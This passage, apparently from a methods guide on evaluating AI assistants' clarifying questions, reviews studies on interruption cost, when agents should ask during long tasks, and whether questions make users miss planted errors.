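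If the measured time loss is negative, people worked faster in the sessions with questions, and the evaluator should check whether they also made more errors or felt more stress. Detecting a change in the error rate takes a lot of data. If 100 participants each answer three questions, and the evaluator checks the first three invoices after each answer, there will be 900 entries. At a normal error rate of 2%, they would contain about 18 errors, so only a large increase would stand out.

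Participants should rate their stress, annoyance and frustration at the end of every session, using the same items whether or not they were asked clarifying questions. A questionnaire after each answer would be another interruption. These ratings can't be added to the seconds lost, but asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption is one way to put both on a common scale.

Some participants will leave a question unanswered, or answer it and not return to the invoices before the session ends. Dropping these cases would exclude the most disruptive interruptions. The evaluator should count unanswered questions separately and, when someone answers but doesn't return to the invoices, record the lag as at least the time left in the session. The median lag and the share of people back at work within a minute are then more useful than the mean.

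Returning to a task is probably easier in a laboratory than at work, because participants have no other work to turn to. In an office, someone who stops to answer a question may see a new email, reply to it and only then remember the spreadsheet they were working on. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged instant messages, email alerts and people's activities, and followed the chain of diversions until people resumed the suspended task. With participants' consent, an evaluator can log the use of a clarifying assistant in the same way, recording only the times of questions and switches between programs, not the contents of documents. Randomly delaying some questions would again provide the comparison.

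## Finding when in a long task a question still helps

An agent that plans a whole trip may take forty steps to search for flights, compare hotels and fill in forms. If it asks the traveller a question before the first step, the question may be unnecessary, because the agent would soon have found the answer in a calendar or an old booking. If it waits until step 30, it has a better idea of what it needs to ask, but it may already have compared dozens of hotels in Portland, Maine, for someone going to Portland, Oregon. A count of questions doesn't distinguish these cases. An evaluator also needs to know how much an answer would still improve the result at each point, and what the agent and the person have lost by then.

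### Supplying the answer at fixed points

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing on 84 tasks from *LHAW*, each with some information removed from the request. They switched off the agent's ability to ask questions and instead had the software send the missing information partway through the run, as a message from the user such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

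The message arrived at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the average number of steps the same model needed when it had the full request. There were two further conditions: in one, the agent had the full request from the start, and in the other, it never got the missing information. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per task, this came to 6,048 runs. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

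The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require the right software tools, SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real code, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a firm. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved when the request lacked the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use).

| When the agent got the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
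|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it at 70% made no difference. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, the models produced JSON, a format for programs, when the user wanted CSV. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five steps. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

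Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while information about inputs keeps its value until about 50%. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by searching the database, so there is less to correct when an answer about inputs comes late.

The figures support this contrast only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, information about inputs raised success by 13 points at 10% of the run but by only 3 points at 30% and 50%. Both kinds of information had lost about three quarters of their early benefit by 30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, both were still useful at 90%, and late information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to at least 0.71, which contradicts the abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

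On TheAgentCompany, agents solved only 20% of the goal tasks even with the full request, so timing could make little difference. Their success rate was between 8% and 12% no matter when they received the information about the goal, and 12% when they never received it.

### How far to trust the curves

These averages come from small groups. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas cover only 18 task-model pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost 6 points. The fall from 0.44 to 0.39 between 50% and 70% is a difference of one pair. Several pairs also share a task, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent pairs would. Gulati and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit after 30% of the run, and up to that point they found one only for goals and constraints in tasks where the missing information caused outright failure.

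Counting the best of three attempts also overstates how often the agent would succeed for someone who runs it once. An agent that succeeds on 40% of independent attempts would score 78% by this measure. Evaluators should report the single-attempt rate as well.

Percentages can hide how early a message arrives. Runs on MCP-Atlas took 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% message arrived after the first or second step. For tasks this short, it may be enough to settle the goal before starting.

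Gulati and colleagues argue that the effect of timing depends mainly on the task, not the model, because different models' results were strongly correlated. But the correlation compares success rates task by task, so it would also be high if the models tended to fail the same tasks regardless of timing. The correlation was highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing had little effect.

A study of web tasks also suggests that the effect of timing depends on the model. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) sent agents necessary information at different points in 165 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the tasks when the message came 20% of the way through the run and on 57% when it came 80% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Without the message, both succeeded on about 14%. Opus, the stronger model, seems to have been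 able to keep the useful parts of its earlier work and repair the rest.

A late answer can also fail because the model treats it as possibly wrong. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed problems while models were still reasoning about them, and they attribute roughly 80% of the resulting errors to this behavior. Adding a short note that the user had confirmed the change eliminated the drop in accuracy on two of the easier sets of math problems. When late answers fail, an evaluator should therefore check whether the agent used them before concluding that they came too late.

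### The commitment bound and wasted work

Gulati and colleagues explain the falling value of an answer by the agent's commitment, the share of its steps so far that depend on the missing information. They propose an upper limit:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the commitment at time t. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 30 points. If 4 of the agent's first 10 steps depended on a guess, C is 0.4 and an answer after step 10 can add at most 18 points.

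The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those steps. This is true of a non-refundable booking but not of a list of hotels, which the agent can replace in a minute. The definition also gives odd results early in a task. If the first step depends on the goal, C is already 1 and the bound implies that the answer has no value, although the agent has lost only one step. Gulati and colleagues did not measure C, so the bound is an untested way of thinking about the problem. It would be more useful to count only steps that the agent can't reverse or has no time to repeat.

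For each run, they measured wasted work as the share of steps before the message whose effects were absent from a run with the full request. If an agent took ten steps before the message and the effects of four were absent from the full-request run, the waste was 40%.

| Wasted work when the message came at | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, share of steps | 0.0% | 13.7% | 21.7% |
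| MCP-Atlas, share of steps | 38.4% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, number of steps | 0.7 | 5.0 | 10.4 |

The share of completed steps that are wasted understates how fast waste grows, because the number of completed steps grows too. In a ten-step run on MCP-Atlas, waste would rise twelvefold, from about 0.4 steps when the question comes 10% of the way through to 4.8 steps at 90%, while the share would rise by less than half. Evaluators should report the number of wasted steps and, where possible, their cost.

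Gulati and colleagues treat the measure as an upper limit on waste, since a step that doesn't appear in the full-request run may still have been useful. For example, an agent can get useful information by listing the tables in a database, even if a better-informed agent would have skipped that step. Two runs with the same full request may also differ by chance, which could explain part of the 38% waste after only one or two steps. Comparing pairs of full-request runs would show how much of the measured waste is due to chance.

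Looking for missing information can use many tokens even when the agent discards nothing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that agents whose instructions were unclear about the context, such as which data source to use, used an average of 66,600 more tokens than agents with complete instructions and were no more successful. An early question might have prevented much of this searching.

### When agents choose the moment themselves

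Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 with each of three models, in which agents could ask a simulated user questions at any point. The sessions covered seven office tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a question | 52% | 23% | 0% |
| Total questions | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Average position of the first question | 43% of the run | 50% of the run | none |

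The agents were not entirely free to decide whether to ask, because the prompt told them that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it. Gemini still never asked. All of these requests had something missing and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in almost half of its sessions, yet Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". Its sessions succeeded less often than Claude's (3% against 11%), but other differences between the models could explain this.

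The paper concludes that no model asked within the best window for the goal. That window comes largely from MCP-Atlas, while the free sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference. The timings aren't quite comparable either. The researchers measured the timing of their own messages as a fraction of a full-request run, but measured the timing of the agents' questions as a fraction of the run in which they occurred, so an agent that gives up soon after asking will seem to have asked late.

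These models are about a year old, but newer ones don't ask much more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with varied personas. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across the benchmark, the models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and asking those earlier would not have made them useful.

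Human freelancers seem to settle most missing requirements early in a conversation. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between clients and software developers on the freelance platform Upwork. Of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came up later, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps don't show when the developers started coding, so some of these early exchanges may have happened after work began.

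However, not every question can come early. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) lists why Anthropic's coding agent stopped, as classified by the model Claude. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it wanted to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. An agent often can't describe the possible approaches until it has examined the code, so an evaluator shouldn't count such a question as late just because it comes at step 20. It would be fairer to measure the delay from the first step at which the agent had enough information to ask.

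Nobody in Gulati and colleagues' experiments had to stop what they were doing to reply, so the curves estimate how much an answer helps the agent, not the best moment to ask a person. People are more likely to have turned to other work later in the run, so a late question may disrupt them more as well as being less helpful to the agent.

### When several agents share one person

Timing becomes harder to judge when one person has several agents at work, because a question from one agent can delay the answer to another's. Wang, Liu and Wang model this as a queue in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question, keep searching or working until the person replies, and withdraw the question if it finds the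 answer first. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

The aim is to minimize the expected value of:

total cost = sum over tasks of (w · C + c · S + κ · Q) + η · H

For each task, C is the number of periods until it is finished, S is the number of searches, Q is the number of questions the agent submits, and H is the number of questions the person answers. The penalties are w for each period of delay, c for each search, κ for notifying the person of each question, and η for each answer. Notifying and answering have separate penalties because a question that the agent withdraws still interrupts the person, but they spend no time answering it.

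In this example, which uses the penalties from one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent has finished everything except the part that needs the missing information. The penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1.5 for a search and 0.5 for an answer. The notification penalty is 0.1, small enough to ignore here. The person is available in a quarter of periods, so the average wait is four periods. The records have a 30% chance of containing the information, and one search has an 80% chance of finding it if it is there, so a search succeeds 24% of the time.

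If this is the only agent, a successful search saves the cost of the answer and four periods of waiting:

expected saving = 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08

The search costs 1.5, so the agent should ask immediately and wait. Now suppose a second agent, which has no records to search, already has a question waiting for the same person. Whichever agent is second in the queue waits another four periods on average. If the first agent finds its own answer, it saves that delay too:

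expected saving = 0.24 × (0.5 + 4 + 4) = 2.04

The search is now worth doing. While the person is away, the first agent should search the records and ask only if it finds nothing. Nothing about its own task has changed, so a rule applied to each agent separately would lead to the same decision in both cases and be wrong in one. One search is enough, because a failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the information. A second search has only about a 6% chance of succeeding, and its expected saving is 0.54.

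Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a single task can always identify which question the person should answer first. In one of their examples, the person should answer agent A before agent B when only those two need help, but B before A when a third agent also needs help. While the person answers B, A will probably find its own answer in the records, which leaves the person free to help the third agent.

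Their model also gives a reason to ask early. An agent with other work to do can ask a question and keep working while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one example, one extra unit of work changes the agent's best first move from searching to asking, and the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so asking more questions can be a sign of good timing.

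An exact solution is impractical for many agents because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then uses the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. Over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. On average, it reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, by 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and by 31% compared with asking in random order.

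Most of that advantage comes from weighing searches against questions, not from coordinating the agents. A rule that weighed them well for each agent separately, ignoring the queue, did only about 1% worse than the pairwise method. Coordination mattered more in larger simulations, where its advantage over the separate rule rose from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers, four purchases at a time. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise method cost an average of 11% less than the separate rule across ten sets of purchases, though the savings varied widely (standard deviation 27%). When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two methods cost the same.

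The results depend on several assumptions. Every answer and everything a successful search finds is correct. The agent never acts on a guess, so the model leaves out the wasted work that Gulati and colleagues measured. The person is equally likely to be available in every period and answers one question at a time, whereas real people often answer several in one sitting. The method also requires an estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers set this probability 0.2 too low, the method did 10% worse than the optimum in the worst case.

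The model's penalties are assumptions too. The person in the supplier test was a script, and nobody measured how much a notification or an answer would burden a real person. With a penalty of 0.1 per notification and 1 per period of delay, ten notifications count as much as one period of delay, which many people would dispute. An evaluator could replace these penalties with measurements of answering time and disruption, then check whether the best policy changes.

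### What to report beside the number of questions

Suppose two agents plan the same trip, and each asks the traveller one question. A correct plan takes 40 steps of half a minute each. These figures are invented:

| | Asks near the start | Asks late |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1 | 1 |
| Steps before the question | 2 | 28 |
| Steps discarded after the answer | 0 | 16 |
| Minutes until the traveller answers | 1 | 20 |
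| Minutes the agent is idle | 1 | 12 |
| Minutes from request to finished plan | 21 | 40 |

Both plans include the same number of questions, but the second takes almost twice as long. The agent spends eight of the 19 extra minutes repeating discarded steps and 11 waiting. Asking sooner would reduce the discarded work, and the agent would be idle for less time if it did more of its other work while the question was pending.

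Evaluators who report how many questions an agent asks should also report the timing of those questions, the wasted work and the waiting time. They should give timing in steps and minutes as well as percentages of the run, since nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. They should also give the number of steps between when the agent could first have asked and when it did. An average position can be misleading, because an agent that asks half its questions at the start and half at the end has the same average as one that always asks in the middle.

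An agent with other work to do loses less time than the person takes to reply. When one person answers several agents, the evaluator should separate the time a question spends in the queue from the time the person spends answering it. Otherwise a question may look difficult only because the person was busy with another agent.

The person may be waiting as well. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes people who switch to other activities while an agent works, which can fragment their attention, and others who watch it and wonder whether they are wasting their time. When measuring the person's time, the evaluator should count only the minutes spent watching as waiting.

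## Testing trust and whether users still catch errors

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that they have a dog and a $180 limit, then books the hotel it suggests without checking the pet policy or the price. The log would show the same quick, smooth exchange whether or not the hotel accepted dogs. To tell whether clarifying questions make people careless, an evaluator has to record how much people trust the assistant and what they do with both correct and faulty answers.

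Trust is how dependable a person says the assistant is, and reliance is what the person does with its output. The two often differ. Someone may distrust a booking assistant but use it because the hotel offers no other way to book, while someone else may trust it and still check every price. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately.

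### Trust scales

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". The researcher reverses the ratings of the unfavourable statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, then averages all 12.

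McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested this scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) and developed a short form with three statements, on confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. In one test, people read about an assistant that had previously helped them choose a phone plan. The short form averaged 5.22 when the plan had been a good one and 2.66 when it had poor reception and too little data. The full scale averaged 5.05 and 3.45. Researchers can use the short form after every task, which would be tedious with the full scale's 12 statements.

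None of the three statements is about honesty, but scores also fell when the assistant had secretly favoured sponsored plans. A more serious limitation is that McGrath and colleagues compared trust scores with people's stated intentions to follow the assistant, not with their behaviour. People rated both trust and intention in the same questionnaire about an imaginary assistant, so these ratings probably agreed more closely than trust and behaviour would in real use.

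Scores from different questionnaires aren't interchangeable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes another common questionnaire, which has 19 items and gives separate scores for factors such as reliability, understanding and the developers' intentions. A trust score alone can't show whether the trust is deserved. An average of 6 out of 7 is reasonable if the assistant is almost always right but worrying if it is often wrong.

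### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means using correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, measures it by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An evaluator needs both rates because someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second, while someone who rejects everything does the reverse. Rejecting correct output, or underreliance, also wastes effort because the person redoes work that was already right.

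Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to make a decision alone, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise it. Researchers can then set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which reveal little about reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of this kind:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

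relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

These measures don't suit most tests of clarifying questions. Someone who asks for a hotel usually has no particular hotel in mind, and having to find one first might make them examine the assistant's suggestion more closely than usual. It is simpler to show people finished answers, some correct and some faulty, and record which they accept.

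### Planting errors

Suppose people accept 60% of answers unchanged when the assistant asks nothing and 75% when it asks questions. If all the answers are correct, the questions have saved people unnecessary revisions, but if many are wrong, the questions may have made people less careful. To tell the difference, the evaluator has to know which answers are wrong. A good assistant may make only a handful of mistakes in hundreds of ordinary sessions, and somebody would have to check every answer to find them. By planting errors, the evaluator gets enough wrong answers and knows in advance which ones they are.

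The planted errors have to be neither obvious nor almost impossible to find. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one answer that contradicted its source and another that broke one of the user's stated requirements. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the contradiction. If hardly anyone finds an error even without clarifying questions, a study can't show that questions make people miss it more often. Zheng and colleagues therefore planted only errors that broke a stated requirement in their main experiment.

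In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week. The faulty answer recommends that the user fit it themselves but mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The correct version has the same structure and about the same length, but the installation takes five days. People could find the error by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. Two researchers checked that each faulty paragraph broke exactly one requirement.

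The study also needs to include correct answers, since people who accept more faulty answers might just be accepting more answers overall. After the experiment, the researchers should explain the errors to participants, as Zheng and colleagues did, so that nobody leaves with false information.

### What people did after clarifying questions

In the main experiment, 180 people each worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as buying earbuds, finding an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two clarifying questions in each scenario before seeing the assistant's answer, and the other half saw an answer straight away. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. They either accepted each answer or selected the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

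| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reviewing each answer | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person's request named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Felt need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
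| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming an error (p = 0.14). The best estimate is that the questions cut the odds of naming an error by almost half, but the study was too small to be sure.

A shorter review time shouldn't count as a benefit by itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on measuring the time AI saves, argues that people who trust a system too much score well on such measures because they check less and finish sooner. It also points out that people who judge a system's reliability correctly may check very little when the stakes are low. Studies therefore need to report review time alongside the share of errors people caught.

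People can reject a faulty answer without catching its error. Those who got no questions rejected 61% of the faulty answers but named the error in only 38%. In 18% of cases they asked for a change somewhere else and left the faulty paragraph alone. Counting every rejection as a caught error would have made people seem much more vigilant than they were. Reading the written requests takes longer than counting clicks but avoids this mistake.

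Acceptance also depended on where the error was. When it was in a part the assistant had asked about, people who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers and named the error in 23%. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%. The figures for errors elsewhere are close to those of the group without questions, so most of the extra acceptance seems to come from the parts the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock scenario, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock themselves. An answer that follows this choice can look right even though the bracket will arrive too late.

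Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three statements in the short trust scale. But 81% of the people who had been asked questions agreed that this made them trust the final response more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the scale measures trust in the assistant rather than in a particular response. The scale results also come from comparing two groups, whereas the 81% had to judge how a question affected them without knowing what they would have thought otherwise. Some may have agreed simply because the statement sounded plausible. Jung and colleagues' study, by contrast, reportedly found that clarifying questions can increase trust. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator who used only the trust scale would have missed the change in what people accepted.

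### Accepting more or judging better

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell correct answers from faulty ones from how readily they accept any answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. They use two quantities:

sensitivity: d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of faulty answers accepted)

threshold: c = −½ · [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of faulty answers accepted)]

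Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 76% becomes about 0.71. If d′ is 0, people accept correct and faulty answers equally often. They tend to accept answers if c is negative and to reject them if it is positive.

Zheng and colleagues don't report this analysis. The following calculation, made here, uses their published percentages:

| | No questions | Two questions |
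|---|---|---|
| z for correct answers accepted | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| z for faulty answers accepted | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | −0.38 |

After clarifying questions, people accepted more answers, both correct and faulty, and were hardly better at telling them apart. Their sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.66, which means that, given one correct and one faulty answer, they would pick the correct one about 68% of the time instead of 65%. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the questions could have made people's judgment noticeably worse or better. Under the same assumption, the interval for the change in their threshold for accepting an answer would run from about −0.6 to −0.1, which excludes zero.

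The calculation pools everyone's decisions, which can make people seem worse at telling answers apart than they are if some accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. Scoring each person separately would avoid this but requires more answers per person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction for small samples, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of items. Each of Zheng and colleagues' participants saw only one correct answer, so after this correction a participant's acceptance rate for correct answers could only be 25% or 75%. A study designed for this analysis should show each person a dozen or more answers, or use a statistical model that estimates individual differences.

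A larger problem is that the group asked clarifying questions got answers that suited them better. Every answer involved three preferences. Without questions, the software picked at random for each preference and matched it half the time, so an answer had a one in eight chance of matching all three. With two questions, the chance was one in two. People who weren't asked questions could therefore have good reasons to reject an answer that Zheng and colleagues counted as correct.

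This could explain much of the change in threshold. Suppose both groups were equally good at spotting errors and equally willing to accept answers that suited them, but the group without questions also rejected a fifth of the answers it would otherwise have accepted, because of unmet preferences. Its acceptance rates would fall from 76% and 52% to 61% and 42%, very close to the 61% and 39% that Zheng and colleagues observed. But people made requests about preferences for 19% of answers without questions and 11% with them, a smaller difference than this example assumes, so unmet preferences probably explain only part of the gap. The stronger evidence that people became careless is that those who had answered questions named errors less often in the parts the assistant had asked about. The higher acceptance rate alone isn't good evidence of carelessness.

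A lower threshold can also be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, but the best threshold also depends on how often answers are wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave both groups the same number of faulty answers, but in real use, clarifying questions might prevent some errors. At the acceptance rates they found for faulty answers, 0.52 with questions and 0.39 without, people would accept fewer faulty answers overall if the questions reduced the assistant's error rate by more than a quarter.

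People can also be too reluctant to accept advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted more, perhaps partly because they had no answer of their own to defend.

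### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question can make people feel that the matter is settled. In ordinary conversation, a suitable reply to a question signals that both people have understood each other. Users who see their choice reflected in the assistant's answer may then feel no need to check that part again. This fits the findings that users felt less need to double-check and missed more errors in the parts the assistant had asked about. But if they felt that the whole task was settled, they should also have missed more errors in the other parts, and there is little sign of that.

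A second explanation is personalization. Parts of the answer that follow the user's own choice look well considered, so people may read them less critically. The part the assistant hadn't asked about followed a random preference, which was wrong half the time. A mismatch there could have drawn attention to that paragraph and helped people find the error in it. The answers as a whole suited people equally well wherever the error was, so overall fit can't explain why people accepted 60% of one kind of answer and 43% of the other. Personalization could explain the gap only by changing which parts people read closely.

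Familiarity could also explain the shorter review time. People who had answered the questions had already read about some of the options, so they may have understood the answer faster. This doesn't explain why they missed more errors in the familiar parts, unless they were mainly looking for their own choice and stopped once they found it. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a third group that reads the same options as background information but isn't asked to choose. This experiment also can't separate the effect of being consulted from the effect of getting an answer that fits better, but the two-by-two design described earlier would.

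It is also unclear whether people failed to notice errors or noticed them and did nothing. At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error and asked whether people had noticed it. When people said they had noticed an error, they had still kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases. Hindsight may have inflated reports of noticing, since an error seems more obvious after someone has pointed it out. Of those who said they had only suspected a problem, 90% kept the paragraph.

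People may have been less careful in the experiment than in everyday use, because they didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the lock. Other conditions probably made them more careful. The instructions told them to compare each answer with the requirements, which stayed listed beside it. Two thirds of the answers were also faulty, far more than most people would tolerate from an assistant they use every day, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

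The results also cover only one kind of error, in answers of about 200 words with three parts. An answer that contradicts what the user just said might be easier to catch after a clarifying question, because the user has a particular choice in mind. A false claim about a hotel's opening hours might go unnoticed with or without one. A study that includes several kinds of error should report them separately, because an average would depend on how many of each kind the researchers planted.

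### Letting people edit and supervise an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested ways to involve people much more deeply in an assistant's work than clarifying questions do. The 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

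Neither supervising the agent's actions nor editing its plans significantly affected people's scores on the trust questionnaire. Their involvement also didn't consistently improve the agent's results. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly on its own, 53% when people supervised its actions, 47% when they edited its plans, and 56% when they did both.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent always missed one of them unless someone edited the plan. With editing, 10–13% of attempts succeeded. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. Supervising the agent's actions helped most in the trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, so most people still missed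 the mistake or couldn't fix it.

He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their measure of calibrated trust counts an answer as right if the person trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average was about 50% in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also score 50%. Averaging the published results for each task shows that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the good ones, so by this measure they didn't distinguish between them.

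But the researchers' definition of a flawed plan makes this look worse than it was. Experts rated the credit card plan 3 out of 5, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of attempts without intervention. The trip plan got 5 out of 5, so trusting it counted as correct, but the agent succeeded in only 6% of attempts. The researchers had asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. A planted error should change the result the person cares about, or the evaluator may count sensible trust as overreliance.

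*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, though they are different ideas. He and colleagues' study also shows how easily the two are confused. Their trust question asked for a belief, and people could answer "yes" and still correct the agent. Evaluators should record both the stated belief and the correction.

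Involving people in the planning made them less confident in the plans, and involving them in the execution made them less confident in the execution. People who answered Zheng and colleagues' questions, however, became more confident. This may be because choosing between two options is easy and gives the impression of progress, while editing a plan exposes people to details they may not understand. Editing plans also increased mental demand and frustration. The model is now several generations old, so its success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the results are still evidence that involving people more doesn't automatically help them spot mistakes.

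### Getting people to check again

Zheng and colleagues proposed three remedies but tested none of them. The assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. It could check its work more thoroughly in the parts it asked about, where users are most likely to miss an error. Or it could ask the user to compare the answer with a particular requirement before accepting it.

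The first remedy could backfire, because people may feel even more certain that they needn't look at the installation of the lock if the assistant marks it as "covered". A more useful display would put the requirement next to the relevant fact, such as "installed within 7 days" beside "bracket arrives in 14 days", so that people can easily check it themselves instead of trusting that the assistant has. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking is harder, and the model in *Counting the Bandages* predicts that making outputs easier to verify would reduce both missed errors and total time.

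Extra checks by the assistant require little of the user beyond a longer wait, but they only help if the assistant can recognize its own mistakes. An evaluator should test these checks separately, by counting how many of the assistant's natural errors they remove. Planted errors can't be used for this test if the software inserts them after the assistant has finished checking.

Asking users to compare the answer with a requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* summarizes earlier research as showing that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that helped. Answering a clarifying question doesn't have the same effect, because people think about what they want rather than whether the answer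 is right.

A medical experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from cognitive forcing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. To test cognitive forcing, the researchers had half of the participants classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer.

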